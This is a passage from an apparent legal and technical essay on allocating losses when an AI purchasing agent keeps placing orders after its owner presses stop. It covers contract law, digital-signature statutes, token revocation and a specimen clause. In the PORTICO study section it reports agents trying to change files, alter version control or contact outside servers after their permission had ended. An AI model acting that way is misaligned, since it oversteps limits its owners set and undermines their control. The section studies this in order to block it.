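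### Negligence and purely financial loss

An owner who can't find a promise or a false statement might argue that the platform was careless. A customer can usually sue for negligence if a faulty machine injures her or burns down her workshop. Courts are much more reluctant to allow such claims when the only loss is money, partly because one mistake can cost a very large number of people money.

Courts are especially reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss when the two sides already have a contract. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), the California Supreme Court refused to let a borrower sue his bank for negligently handling his request to change the terms of his loans, because the claim arose from the loan contract. A platform would argue that a claim over its stop button likewise arises from its contract with the agent's owner. Anthropic's business terms also expressly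 apply their liability cap to negligence, so the owner would seldom recover more in negligence than in contract.

If a court decided that the $8,000 order didn't bind the bicycle maker, the supplier would need its own claim against the platform, with which it has no contract. Two California decisions suggest the range of likely results. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder for taking too long to renovate its premises, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses couldn't sue for the trade they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. The builder's work was bound to affect that particular restaurant, whereas the leak happened to reach many businesses.

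A platform that issues a token specifically for one supplier's ordering service knows exactly who will rely on it, so the supplier's position is closer to the restaurant's. If the same credential works at thousands of websites, the supplier looks more like one of the shops. The supplier's own conduct would count too, so it would be unlikely to recover the cost of an order it accepted after reading the owner's notice.

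Even if the supplier won, the platform might recover its loss from the bicycle maker. AWS requires customers to cover its losses from outsiders' claims about their use of its services, including "any activities under your AWS account", as far as the law permits. The cap doesn't apply to this duty, so a customer could recover at most a year's payments from AWS for a failed revocation, yet owe AWS an unlimited amount if a supplier sued over the same failure. The customer would surely argue that AWS shouldn't collect for its own breach, but the indemnity clause lacks the exception for AWS's breach that appears in the clause on accounts.

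### Consumers and unfair terms

The shopper who had to pay for her agent's $300 debit purchase could also try to recover the money from the platform. If she paid $20 a month, Anthropic's consumer terms would cap its liability at $120. *Limitation of Liability*, by ConductAtlas, reports that OpenAI's consumer terms set the cap at the greater of 12 months' payments and $100, which would be $240 for her. Anthropic's terms also exclude liability for direct losses, so its cap matters to her only if a court refuses to enforce that exclusion. She couldn't easily find better terms elsewhere, because ConductAtlas lists clauses limiting liability at 287 of the 352 platforms it tracks.

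She can challenge such clauses under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms. Under the directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. Its list of suspect terms includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly. A clause that left a French shopper with no remedy when the stop button failed would be an obvious candidate. A court would object less to a clause that made her responsible only for purchases she had asked for.

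American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but unconscionability is harder to prove. Courts generally look for both unfairness in how the parties made the contract, such as a take-it-or-leave-it form, and a harsh result. The shopper can easily show that the contract was a take-it-or-leave-it form. Whether a $120 liability cap is harsh enough is debatable, since the company could hardly offer unlimited liability for the price of a cheap subscription.

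Anthropic warns consumers that some jurisdictions don't allow all of the exclusions in its terms, and in September 2025 AWS amended its liability and indemnity clauses to refer to limits imposed by law. The European directive doesn't protect the bicycle maker, because it covers only people acting outside their business.

### When the platform is also the seller

Sometimes the platform and the counterparty are the same company. If a customer deletes a Google key and a program uses it to run up $2,000 of Gemini charges over the next 16 minutes, Google is the company billing the customer.

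Under agency law, that would put Google in a worse position than the supplier at 12:10. The customer deleted the key in Google's console, so Google received the instruction before it accepted any of the later requests. A seller that has heard directly from its customer can't easily claim it reasonably believed the permission continued, and Google controls how fast the deletion reaches its servers.

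Google can instead rely on contract terms that make the customer responsible for any use of the account and exclude fees from the liability cap. The customer can dispute the bill in good faith before it is due, but if Google accepts that the bill was wrong, it gives credit for its services, not cash. AWS customers must pay without deducting anything for a counterclaim, but they can invoke the exception for activity caused by AWS's breach if they can identify a promise about revocation that AWS broke.

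### Who should bear the loss?

Two principles can guide a court where the contract and precedents don't settle who bears the loss. Judge Ashhurst stated the older one in *Lickbarrow v Mason* (1787): when one of two innocent people must bear a loss caused by a third person, it should fall on the one who enabled the third person to cause it. Brett's remark in *Drew v Nunn* is a version of this idea. Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), focused more on prevention and argued for placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented them most cheaply.

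Under these principles, the supplier bears the loss on the $5,000 order. It had read the notice, so it was no longer relying innocently on anything the owner had done, and it could have prevented the loss at almost no cost by contacting the workshop.

They can disagree about the $8,000 order. Between the owner and the supplier, the owner enabled the loss by giving the agent access to the ordering account. But she had already pressed stop, and the platform may have been able to prevent the loss more cheaply than either of them. Suppose 10,000 companies use the platform's purchasing agents, and failed stops cause 100 losses of $8,000 a year, or $800,000 in total. Any of three measures would prevent them:

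- The platform could issue shorter tokens and fix its stop command, for $200,000 a year.
- The companies' 5,000 suppliers could check every token's status, for $100 each, or $500,000.
- The 10,000 companies could each keep someone ready to phone suppliers at once, for $60 each, or $600,000.

The platform is the cheapest cost avoider on these invented figures, and a $200,000 repair would prevent $800,000 of losses. However, if each company pays it $150 a month and the 12-month cap applies, the platform's liability for the 100 losses can't exceed $180,000, so it would save money by leaving the fault alone. If its terms exclude the losses altogether, only the fear of losing customers gives it a reason to make the repair.

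Some cap on the platform's liability is reasonable because the platform doesn't know whether an agent is buying $80 of paper or $80,000 of machinery, and customers pay similar fees for both. The owner knows the stakes and can easily reduce the loss per order by limiting how much her agent may spend. But the platform has more control over the delay, and a cap tied to fees is the same whether the platform caused a delay of 40 seconds or 40 minutes.

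The principles also conflict over a leaked Google key. The customer who let the key leak enabled the thief, and until she deleted it she was best placed to prevent the loss. After deletion she could do little about the key itself, while Google had other credentials that stopped working within seconds or about a minute. Calabresi's approach would therefore probably move the later losses to Google, unless making the old keys stop working faster would cost more than it saved. Customers would still have a reason to protect their keys, because they would bear any losses a thief caused before they clicked "delete".

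Courts would struggle to apply Calabresi's cheapest-avoider test to every disputed order, because they would need figures for what each party could have done and at what cost. The supplier also needs to know when an order arrives, not after a trial, whether it can rely on it. The older principle therefore works better between the owner and the supplier. Calabresi's test makes more sense between the owner and the platform, who have a continuing contract and can investigate afterwards. The bicycle maker would then pay the supplier for the $8,000 order and recover from the platform the part of the loss that the faulty stop button caused. With a 12-month cap like those in the business terms above, the bicycle maker would recover at most $1,800.

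## Have laws on digital signatures already fixed who bears such losses?

Legislators faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when businesses began to sign documents with digital keys. A thief could copy a key, and other people might keep trusting it after its owner had reported the theft. Several laws tried to define each party's duties in advance.

People sign digital documents with a private key, as issuers sign self-contained tokens, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check shows only that the two keys belong together. An impostor could publish a public key under someone else's name, so a company called a certifier checks the signer's identity and issues a digital certificate, a signed statement that the public key is hers. If she loses control of the private key before the certificate expires, the certifier can revoke the certificate and add it to a public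 list of revoked certificates.

The certificate's holder corresponds to the principal, the certifier to a platform that issues credentials, and the relying party (anyone who acts on the signature) to the counterparty. A signature made with a stolen key still passes the mathematical check, just as a self-contained token does after a stop command. *The Essential Role of Trusted Third Parties in Electronic Commerce* (Froomkin, 1996) uses the example of a purchasing agent. A seller who receives the purchasing agent's signed order needs to know that her certificate is still valid, because she may have left her job or found that someone has learned her passwords.

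### Three sets of duties

The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Electronic Signatures* (2002) contains a text that UNCITRAL completed in 2001. Like UNCITRAL's later model law on automated contracting, it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Its main duties are these:

- **Holder (Article 8):** She must take reasonable care to prevent unauthorized use of her key. If she knows that someone has compromised it, or knows of circumstances that create a substantial risk of this, she must notify the people likely to rely on it without undue delay.
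- **Certifier (Article 9):** It must follow its own stated policies and give relying parties a reasonably accessible way to find out whether the key is valid.
- **Relying party (Article 11):** It must take reasonable steps to check whether the certificate is valid, suspended or revoked, and must observe any limits on its use.

The holder can give notice through the certifier, if the certifier provides a way to do so. This would greatly help an owner with forty suppliers. But the certifier has to ensure timely revocation only if it offers that service. If it doesn't offer it, it only has to let relying parties find that out.

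Under the Model Law, each party "shall bear the legal consequences" of failing in its duties, but the law doesn't specify those consequences. UNCITRAL (2001) describes the duties as basic rules of conduct that may serve as guidelines for assessing liability. A court could use them to decide who had been careless, but would need national law to decide what that party owed, or who should bear a loss that occurred even though everyone had done their duty.

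### The European 24-hour rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, is more exact. Its strictest rules cover "qualified" certificates, which only officially approved and regularly audited certifiers can issue. Under Article 24, a certifier that decides to revoke such a certificate must publish the revocation "in a timely manner, and in any event within 24 hours" of receiving the request. The revocation takes effect as soon as it is published and cannot be reversed.

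The certifier must also let any relying party check a certificate's status automatically, reliably and free of charge. Amendments in 2024 did not change the 24-hour limit, when revocation takes legal effect, or the free status check.

Certifiers can work faster than the 24-hour limit. Halcom, a Slovenian certifier, promises to revoke qualified certificates within four hours. A certifier that could have published a revocation in ten minutes but took 23 hours might be in breach, because the duty to act in a timely manner applies within the 24 hours too.

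Under Article 13, which the 2024 amendments reworded, certifiers are liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by failing to meet their obligations. If a qualified certifier causes damage by breaking a rule, the law presumes it was at fault unless it proves otherwise. Qualified certifiers must also have enough money or insurance to pay claims. The AI platforms' terms described earlier give customers no comparable protection.

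However, a certifier isn't liable for losses from uses beyond its stated limits if it told its customers about those limits in advance and third parties can recognize them. The supplier could therefore see a limit before cutting any metal, but it wouldn't normally see a cap in the contract between the bicycle maker and its platform.

### Utah's attempt

Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 went further in tying liability to particular moments. Biddle (1996), then a law student, describes the amended Act in *Misplaced Priorities*. The holder had to take reasonable care of her private key until notice of revocation ended that duty. Revocation also released the certifier from its promises about the certificate. An approved online database of certificates was liable for failing to publish a revocation only if more than one business day had passed since it received notice, so a notice that arrived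 on Friday afternoon could go unpublished until Monday afternoon. A person who unreasonably relied on a signature bore the risk that it was forged.

Each certificate could state a "recommended reliance limit", an amount of money beyond which nobody should rely on it. The limit capped what a database operator owed for late publication and what a licensed certifier owed for certain errors in a certificate. Neither had to pay for lost profits.

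A certifier also needs to know that a request to revoke is genuine, and checking takes time. The *Minnesota Electronic Authentication Act*, which closely followed Utah's wording, addressed this by separating suspension from revocation. The certifier had one business day to revoke a certificate after receiving the holder's written request and adequate evidence of her identity. But unless their contract provided otherwise, it had to suspend the certificate for up to 48 hours if anyone claiming to be the holder, her employee or a close relative asked, and it didn't have to check the claim. If the certifier was unavailable, a county clerk could suspend the certificate.

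This arrangement seems sensible for emergencies, because a false alarm stops the holder from signing for two days at most, while a delay for identity checks could let a thief sign many orders. A similar rule would help an owner who can't cancel a bank payment because her only security device is connected to the agent.

Utah's treatment of holders is harder to defend. In an example that Biddle adapts from the drafters, a virus copies Susan's private key and a thief uses it to cash a $10,000 electronic check on her account. A court would presume that the signature was hers and that she meant to sign, and she would probably need clear and convincing evidence to overcome these presumptions. To avoid bearing the whole loss, she would also have to show that she had taken reasonable care of the key, but the Act didn't specify whether that included protecting her computer against viruses.

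Biddle thought the federal law behind Regulation E would override the Act in Susan's case and limit her loss to $50. That depended on whether her key was an "access device". An American Bar Association committee had asserted that a private key was not one, but Biddle replied that a disk or card holding the key fitted the definition. The shopper whose AI agent pays with a token would face much the same dispute.

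Froomkin noted in 1996 that no certifier had yet qualified for the Act's protection. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* repealed the whole Act in 2006. According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, the technology had not caught on in the state, and two laws from 2000, one of them UETA, had made it awkward to favour a single kind of electronic signature. The repeal is weak evidence against Utah's rules on losses because those rules may hardly have been used.

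### One forged order at three times

Suppose an intruder copies the bicycle maker's signing key. The owner discovers this at noon and immediately asks the certifier to revoke the certificate. The certifier publishes the revocation at 16:00. The intruder uses the key to sign one $8,000 order for custom parts, and the supplier receives it at once. Who bears the loss depends partly on when the intruder signs.

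| Time of the forged order | UNCITRAL's Model Law | eIDAS, with a qualified certificate | Utah's Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00, before the request | The owner answers for any carelessness with the key | The certificate is valid; contract law decides whether the order binds her | A court presumes that she signed; she bears the loss if she was careless with the key |
| 14:00, after the request but before publication | The owner has given notice; the certifier may answer for the delay if it offered timely revocation | The certificate is still valid; the certifier is liable only if four hours was not timely | As at 11:00, because no notice of revocation has appeared |
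| 17:00, after publication | The supplier answers for failing to take reasonable steps to check | The certificate is invalid | The owner's duty of care has ended; the supplier bears the risk if its reliance was unreasonable |

The 17:00 order is the easiest to decide, since the supplier could have learned of the revocation in seconds. A careful supplier checking the certificate at 14:00 would have found nothing wrong. The owner had also acted promptly, and the certifier was well within its 24-hour limit. Under eIDAS the certificate was still valid at 14:00, because relying parties can act only on what the certifier has published.

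Even if the certificate is valid, however, the owner doesn't necessarily have to pay. eIDAS leaves the law on the validity of contracts unchanged, so she can still argue that she never signed the order or authorized anyone else to sign it. The supplier would have to show that her conduct made her responsible, for example because she had left the key on an unprotected computer.

If she had also emailed the supplier at 12:05, the supplier could hardly claim at 14:00 that it reasonably believed the order was hers. Until 16:00, her email would protect her better against that supplier than her request to the certifier would. The request protects her against sellers she has never heard of, but only once the certifier acts on it.

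The intruder might also sign at 17:00 but date the order 11:00 to avoid the revocation. Under eIDAS, the certificate must have been valid at the time of signing, so the supplier would need reliable evidence of that time. A date typed into the order is weak evidence, but an independent time stamp could prove that the signature existed before 16:00.

The same test would preserve the $6,000 order that the bicycle maker's own agent queued at 11:58, if the agent had signed it with a valid certificate, because revoking the certificate later would not invalidate the signature. Zhu and Wang's barrier might still stop the order at 18:00.

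Suppose instead that the certifier still hasn't published the revocation at 13:00 the next day, 25 hours after the request, when the supplier accepts the forged order. The supplier makes the parts for $6,000, can't sell them to anyone else, and can't hold the owner to the contract. The certifier has broken the 24-hour rule under eIDAS, and the supplier has a good claim against it for at least the $6,000 unless the certifier can disprove fault.

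Suppose a database's operator had failed to publish a revocation for more than a business day, and the certificate had a reliance limit of $5,000. Under Utah's Act, the supplier could recover at most $5,000 from the operator, and nothing for its lost $2,000 profit. But the supplier would have seen before starting work that the order was $3,000 over the limit.

### Where the parallel fails

These rules depend on strangers being able to check whether a credential is still valid. Agents' access tokens often have no public status list, and token introspection is usually open only to services that the issuer recognizes. The bicycle maker's supplier had no way to check whether the agent's token had been revoked, and a court couldn't reasonably blame it for not checking. A duty like the one in Article 11 would therefore give the owner little protection.

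Copying the European rule on legal effect could even make the owner's position worse. If revoking a token took effect only on publication, and the platform published nothing, the token would remain legally valid until it expired at 12:40. The supplier could then argue that the $5,000 order at 12:30 came with a valid credential, although its staff had read the owner's notice five minutes earlier. Agency law suits this case better because it takes into account what the supplier knew, however the supplier learned it.

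A 24-hour limit is also far too long for a busy agent. At the earlier rate of $325 a minute, the bicycle maker could lose $468,000 in that time. Even Halcom's four hours would allow losses of $78,000.

Another difference is that a certificate normally confirms the identity of the person who holds a key, while an agent's token confirms a permission. Under the Model Law, the holder must give notice when someone has compromised the key or may have done so. An owner who dismisses her agent may have given it the key herself, so it isn't clear that the key has been compromised. Minnesota's definition of forgery fits her case better, because it covers any digital signature created without the authorization of the key's rightful holder. Read literally, it could include signatures an agent creates after a stop command, though the drafters were probably thinking of human forgers.

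The 2024 amendments to eIDAS may narrow this difference. They introduced electronic attestations of attributes, and an attribute can be a "right or permission" of a person, a company or an object. An approved provider might therefore be able to attest that a particular agent may order parts for the bicycle maker. The provider of a qualified attestation would have to publish any revocation within 24 hours and let the supplier check the attestation's status for free. This would resemble the registry for agents that Blycha and colleagues propose, with a deadline already set by law.

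An ordinary access token lacks those protections. A customer might argue that a platform's signed tokens are attestations of a permission, but the revocation deadline applies only to qualified attestations. eIDAS also excludes services used only within a closed system set up by agreement among a defined group. A platform that issues tokens solely to its own customers and a fixed list of suppliers could argue that it runs such a system.

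## How can the delay be shortened, or its losses limited in advance?

A fee-based cap may leave the bicycle maker with most of its loss, so the maker has good reason to act before anything goes wrong. Engineers can shorten the time an old credential works, or limit what an agent can do with it. The parties can also agree on who pays for any orders that still get through.

### Shorter tokens

One option Subramanian and Sengupta list is to make every token last about five minutes, so the agent has to return to the issuer twelve times an hour. With such short-lived tokens, the bicycle maker's agent would have lost access before either order.

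Short-lived tokens put more load on the issuer, increase the risk from outages, and can interrupt long tasks. South notes that a long task may outlast its first access token, so the agent has to renew the token partway through. If an ordinary fault makes the renewal fail, the agent might already have cancelled an order with one supplier but not yet placed the replacement with another.

A short lifetime achieves little if the agent can exchange its token for one that lasts longer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) prevents this by requiring a delegated permission to expire no later than the permission it came from. An agent that exchanged its token at 12:39 would then lose access when the original token expired at 12:40, instead of at 13:39. The rule is easy to apply because the issuer only has to compare two expiry times. However,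 it rules out the overnight jobs for which some issuers deliberately grant longer access.

### A status check before expensive orders

A supplier can avoid most of the burden of checking tokens by checking them only for large orders. If the supplier had asked the platform about the agent's token before accepting any order above $1,000, and hadn't cached the answers, it would have refused both the $8,000 and the $5,000 orders. The delay would have been close to zero for orders above $1,000, but still 40 minutes for smaller ones.

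If a supplier checks only individual orders above $1,000, an agent stuck in a loop could place forty orders of $900, totaling $36,000, without triggering a check. Applying the threshold to a running total is safer, because the supplier then checks again before its unchecked orders from the agent exceed $1,000 in total.

When one agent gets its permission from another, Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that each token refer to its parent, so that a service can follow the chain back to the owner. Cancelling any token would then disable everything below it. If each query takes 50 milliseconds, checking a chain of four takes 200 milliseconds. They also describe a method in which services test tokens against a published cryptographic value, but warn that the cryptography is complex.

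### Revocation messages between companies

The platform can send the supplier a message when the owner presses stop, instead of waiting for the supplier to ask. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final standards for such messages. The Shared Signals Framework covers how systems send each other security events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, or CAEP, defines particular events, including "session revoked".

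For the bicycle maker, the process would work roughly like this:

1. The supplier subscribes to the platform's messages about the agent.
2. The owner presses stop, and the platform signs a message that the agent's session has ended.
3. The platform pushes the message to the supplier, or the supplier's system collects it the next time it polls.
4. The supplier's system checks the signature and tells every ordering server to refuse the agent.

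The supplier could learn of the revocation within seconds if the message is pushed to it, but with polling it may not learn until its next poll. When Liu and colleagues set one of two receivers to poll, its gateway kept allowing calls until the receiver collected the message. After that, both gateways refused all 225 test calls.

The standards don't oblige a supplier to take part. The OpenID Foundation describes CAEP as a set of events that "cooperating" senders and receivers exchange, and that receivers can use to reduce access. Its *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange these events, but doesn't require support for every use it describes. An owner should therefore ask whether her supplier acts on revoked sessions, as well as whether it supports Shared Signals.

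A bare message that a session has ended may not count as legal notice. A draft of CAEP from the OpenID Foundation has an optional field for explaining an event to a user in ordinary language. A platform could use this field to state that the agent no longer acts for the bicycle maker.

Lost messages are a harder problem, because after a failure like the one at the blocked relay, the platform treats the message as delivered and polling won't recover it. Liu and colleagues simulated ten designs with 1,000 gateways each. With 20 percent of normal deliveries blocked, a design that combined push with a separate repair route let through fewer than one stale call per gateway, compared with about 50 for a design that polled a log. At 50 percent, the repair design still let through fewer than two, but its traffic rose to 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set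 beforehand.

### One request to revoke everything

An owner may not know which tokens her agent holds. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way to tell an issuer, in a single request, to revoke all of a user's tokens. For example, a company's login provider could send the request when an employee leaves, or a security tool could send it after detecting an intruder.

The issuer must then cancel all the user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. An issuer that can't cancel access tokens may still comply, as under RFC 7009, so the bicycle maker's agent could have kept ordering until 12:40. The issuer's success reply means only that revocation has begun. The issuer can choose whether to send a Shared Signals message when it has finished.

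The request can also cut off more than the agent. If the agent works through its owner's account, the request would log her out on all her devices, perhaps just when she needs to cancel the agent's orders. An attacker who could send these requests could lock out a whole company, so Parecki recommends tight restrictions on who may send them.

Parecki, who works at Okta, published the latest version of the draft in February 2026 as an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards. The task force's page lists the draft as expired since 28 August, with no formal standing. Companies can still use the design, but an owner can't assume that her platform supports it.

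### Caps on what an agent can do

All these measures limit time, but an issuer can also limit how many operations an agent may perform before renewing its credential. Parakhin shows that if an agent has used k operations out of a budget of n when the owner revokes its credential, it can perform at most n − k more, however fast it works. In the simulation where a credential valid for 60 steps allowed 6,000 requests, a credential limited to 50 operations allowed exactly 50. The drawback is that the agent must renew its credential once every n operations, so renewals amount to 2 percent of operations with a budget of 50 and 10 percent with a budget of 10.

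A cap on operations does much less for slow agents. In Parakhin's banking simulation, agents acted in only about half of the time steps. A budget of 60 operations let through an average of 32 unauthorized operations, slightly more than the 30 that a time limit allowed, because the credentials would have expired before the agents used up their budgets. His largest reported improvement, a 184-fold reduction, is less impressive than it sounds because he compared the cap with credentials that lasted 3,000 steps in a 300-step simulation, so none could expire. It is best to set both limits and end the credential when either is reached.

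A cap on the number of operations doesn't limit the harm each one does, so a purchasing agent needs a limit on money as well. Subramanian and Sengupta propose writing spending limits into the token itself. In their example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent $5,000 for a trip to Paris, and it passes $1,500 of it to an agent that books flights.

Suppose the bicycle maker's 60-minute token allowed at most three orders of up to $500 each. The next table compares this token with the original, assuming orders average $6,500 without the $500 cap and $500 with it. The goods are custom-made, so the whole price is lost.

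| What the agent does after the stop | Loss without a cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Places three orders an hour, with 30 minutes left on the token | $9,750 on average | $750 on average |
| Places three orders an hour, with 60 minutes left | $19,500 | $1,500 |
| Gets stuck in a loop and places one order a minute, with 60 minutes left | $390,000 | $1,500 |

The revocation delay is the same in both columns, but with the cap, the agent's speed hardly matters. The cap would also have blocked the two actual orders, since both were above $500.

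This cap would be too low for the bicycle maker, which often needs to place orders of $8,000. A person would have to approve nearly every order, so the agent would be of little use. The cap would suit an agent that buys screws and packing tape. For custom parts, the owner could set a higher limit and have the supplier check the token's status before each order.

The cap also has to apply across renewed and shared tokens. If every new token came with its own $1,500 budget, an agent that ran all day could spend $36,000, although it would get no more budgets after the owner pressed stop. If it gave copies of its token to two sub-agents and each had its own count, they could spend $3,000 between them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) warns that limits on individual agents don't preserve the limit on the whole task. The system needs a shared record of what each operation has reserved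 or spent. When an agent retries a purchase, the system also has to treat the original as possibly complete, because a service may block the duplicate without reporting whether the original went through.

### Permission that ends with the subtask

An agent often needs a permission for only part of its work. If the permission ends as soon as that part is finished, the owner has less to revoke later. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this idea on agents that write software, using a system called PORTICO.

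PORTICO sits between the AI model and its tools. In one task, an agent had to carry a change from one program file into another, but it could access only the first file at the start. When it requested the second, PORTICO checked the request against rules written for the task and issued a temporary handle, a reference the agent had to present each time it used the file. Once the tests passed, PORTICO removed the handle and refused any attempt to use it again.

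Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Agents completed the work in all ten runs with each system. When they later tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the comparison system in none. In six further cases with a live model, agents tried to change files, alter version-control data or contact outside servers after their permission had ended. PORTICO blocked all six attempts and the comparison system blocked none.

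The clean split isn't surprising, because withdrawal was the only feature that the comparison system lacked. The test shows that the mechanism works as designed, under these assumptions:

- Every action passes through PORTICO, with no other route to the files or the network.
- The catalog of tools correctly identifies what each action would affect.
- The signal that a subtask has ended comes from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO itself ran, and not from the agent's own claim.
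- PORTICO handles requests one at a time, or checks the handle again immediately before each action takes effect.

The rules for each task also have to be right. In a set of tasks that often needed extra permissions, agents using PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 when they had a fixed list of allowed tools. In tests on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 runs, compared with all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some permissions ended too early, and the agent either had no approved way to get them back or didn't ask.

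If the bicycle maker's agent had received permission to buy parts for one batch of bicycles, and had finished at 11:50, a similar system would have ended its permission ten minutes before the owner pressed stop. It would help much less with an agent whose job is to keep the workshop stocked, because that job never ends. Withdrawing access also doesn't erase what an agent has already read, so a program that has read a supplier's price list may still have the prices in its context after it loses the file.

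### A specimen clause

Technical measures reduce the number of late orders, but the parties still need to agree who pays for the rest. The European Law Institute's draft terms don't cover the withdrawal of a system already in use, so the parties would have to write their own. A short clause for the bicycle maker (the Buyer), its supplier and its platform might read:

1. The Buyer may end the Agent's authority by a notice that identifies the Agent and states that it no longer acts for the Buyer. The notice takes effect when it reaches the Supplier's revocation address, whether or not anyone reads it.
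2. The Platform shall send this notice within one minute of the Buyer's stop command. From then on, it shall report the Agent's credential as invalid.
3. Before accepting an order above $1,000, the Supplier shall ask the Platform whether the credential is valid. It shall refuse the order if the answer is no, or if it gets no answer.
4. From ten minutes after the notice takes effect, the Supplier shall refuse all orders from the Agent. It shall also hold any earlier order on which work has not begun, and the Buyer may cancel that order without charge.
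5. The Supplier bears the loss on any order that it accepts in breach of paragraph 3 or 4. The Platform bears the loss on any other order that gets through because of its breach of paragraph 2, up to $50,000 for each stop command, despite any lower limit in its other terms. The Buyer bears all remaining losses.
6. Each party shall keep time-stamped records of stop commands, notices, status checks and orders for two years, and shall keep its clocks accurate to within one second.

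Suppose the owner presses stop at noon. Except where noted in the table, the platform's notice reaches the supplier at 12:01, and the supplier then has until 12:11 to block the agent. The table also includes a $600 order at 12:05 to show what happens when an order is below the threshold for a status check.

| Order | What happens | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12:05, $600 | Everyone complies, and the order goes through | Bicycle maker |
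| 12:10, $8,000 | The supplier checks, learns that the credential is invalid and refuses | No loss |
| 12:10, $8,000 | The supplier skips the check | Supplier |
| 12:10, $8,000 | The platform wrongly reports the credential as valid | Platform |
| 12:30, $5,000 | The supplier ignores the notice it received at 12:01 | Supplier |
| 12:30, $5,000 | The platform sends no notice and reports the credential as valid; the owner's own notice arrives at 12:25 | Platform |

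In the last row, the supplier hasn't broken the clause, because it made the required check and had until 12:35 to act on the owner's notice. The fixed period avoids an argument over whether five minutes was long enough.

Paragraph 4 also covers the $6,000 order that the agent placed at 11:58 for production at 18:00. The supplier has to hold the order from 12:11, and the owner can cancel it without charge instead of paying the supplier's lost profit of $1,500, which she would probably owe under ordinary sales law. Because the supplier gives up that profit, it might ask for a cancellation fee or slightly higher prices. It might also object to refusing large orders whenever the platform is offline, and ask to telephone the owner instead.

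The platform is the party most likely to refuse to sign. On the invented figures used earlier, failed stops cost its 10,000 customers $800,000 a year, or $80 each. It could cover that by adding about $7 to a monthly fee of $150, and could keep the money if it repaired the stop button. But a small customer may have no power to negotiate. The owner and the supplier could then sign a version without the platform, but they would have to decide which of them pays for the platform's mistakes. The owner would probably pay, since she chose the platform.

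### Records that prove the times

A clause that allocates losses by the minute depends on evidence of what happened in each minute. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages, each needing its own evidence. The last column shows who would hold that evidence in the bicycle maker's case.

| Stage | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer revokes the credential | Entry in the issuer's records | Platform |
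| The issuer queues a message | Entry in the outgoing queue | Platform |
| The receiving system acknowledges the message | The acknowledgement | Platform and supplier |
| The receiving system stores the message | The stored message | Supplier |
| Every gateway begins to refuse the credential | A receipt from each gateway | Supplier |
| No forbidden action takes effect during a set period | Separate records of completed actions | Supplier |

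The paper proves that nobody can confirm a complete revocation from the records of the first four stages alone, because those records look the same whether or not the gateways ever get the message. Only one of its eight scripted cases was a complete revocation. A rule that relied on the stored message wrongly approved the other seven, one that relied on gateway receipts wrongly approved five, and a check of all six stages wrongly approved none. The researchers wrote both the cases and the checker, so the figures illustrate the danger of stopping the check early but don't measure how often it causes errors in practice.

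Paragraph 1 of the specimen clause requires only that the notice reach the supplier, and the acknowledgement is good evidence that it did. To show that the supplier broke paragraph 4, the bicycle maker needs the record of the order itself. The supplier holds most of this evidence, so the owner should ask for copies of the acknowledgement and any refusals as they occur.

Shared Signals messages are useful here because the sender signs them. According to slides from a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, the signature protects a message from alteration and makes it hard for the sender to deny having sent it. But it doesn't prove that the sender's clock was right. If the supplier's clock were two minutes slow, an order accepted at 12:12 would appear to have arrived at 12:10, inside the ten-minute period. For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues required all 16 machines to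 keep their clocks within 10 milliseconds of each other. Accuracy to within one second is enough for an agent that places three orders an hour, but not for one that places hundreds a second.

### The Autonomy Under Law proposal

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, would build terms like these into the software that handles each transaction. A company would register its agent and link it to a contract that a computer can partly apply. A checkpoint called a legal interlock would compare each proposed act with the contract before allowing it. Each counterparty would have one too.

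When the owner withdrew the agent's authority, the system that holds the agent's legal status would send the revocation to the agent's interlock and then to its counterparties' interlocks. It would also invalidate every credential derived from the agent's, so the owner wouldn't have to stop each sub-agent separately. The registry would record the change afterwards.

The system would record when the agent's legal authority ended and when the agent actually stopped. If the authority ends at 12:00:01 and the supplier's interlock begins to refuse the agent at 12:00:04, both companies have a record of the three-second gap. The contract could state who bears any loss during the gap, or fix the amount in advance.

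If the message never reached the supplier, its interlock would keep accepting the credential until it expired, which for the bicycle maker's token would again be at 12:40. The proposal therefore still depends on short-lived credentials when delivery fails, although it would at least measure the resulting gap.

Blycha and colleagues suggest that a revocation should count as notice once the system records it. This rule would protect the owner well but move the risk of a failed delivery to the supplier. If the system recorded the revocation at noon and the message got lost, the supplier would be treated as notified even though it had received nothing, and might have to bear the $8,000 loss. For this reason, the specimen clause counts notice from when the message arrives. A supplier that agrees to count notice from the time of recording should insist on a reliable way to check the agent's status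 before each large order.

If the contract gives the other party time to remedy a problem, the system delays the revocation until that time has passed. That may be fair when a supplier is late with a delivery, but a 24-hour delay would be disastrous for an agent stuck in a loop. The contract should exempt the owner's own stop command from this delay.

Nobody has yet shown that the architecture works as a whole. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer but have published no results. They have deferred the detailed specification of the protocol for verifying an agent's authority. They describe their claims to prevent certain failures as design claims that still need a formal specification and an explicit threat model. They also have a commercial interest. Their paper refers to related provisional patent applications that a company, LexChip, filed in Australia and the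 United States for enforcing such rules on a device's own chip.

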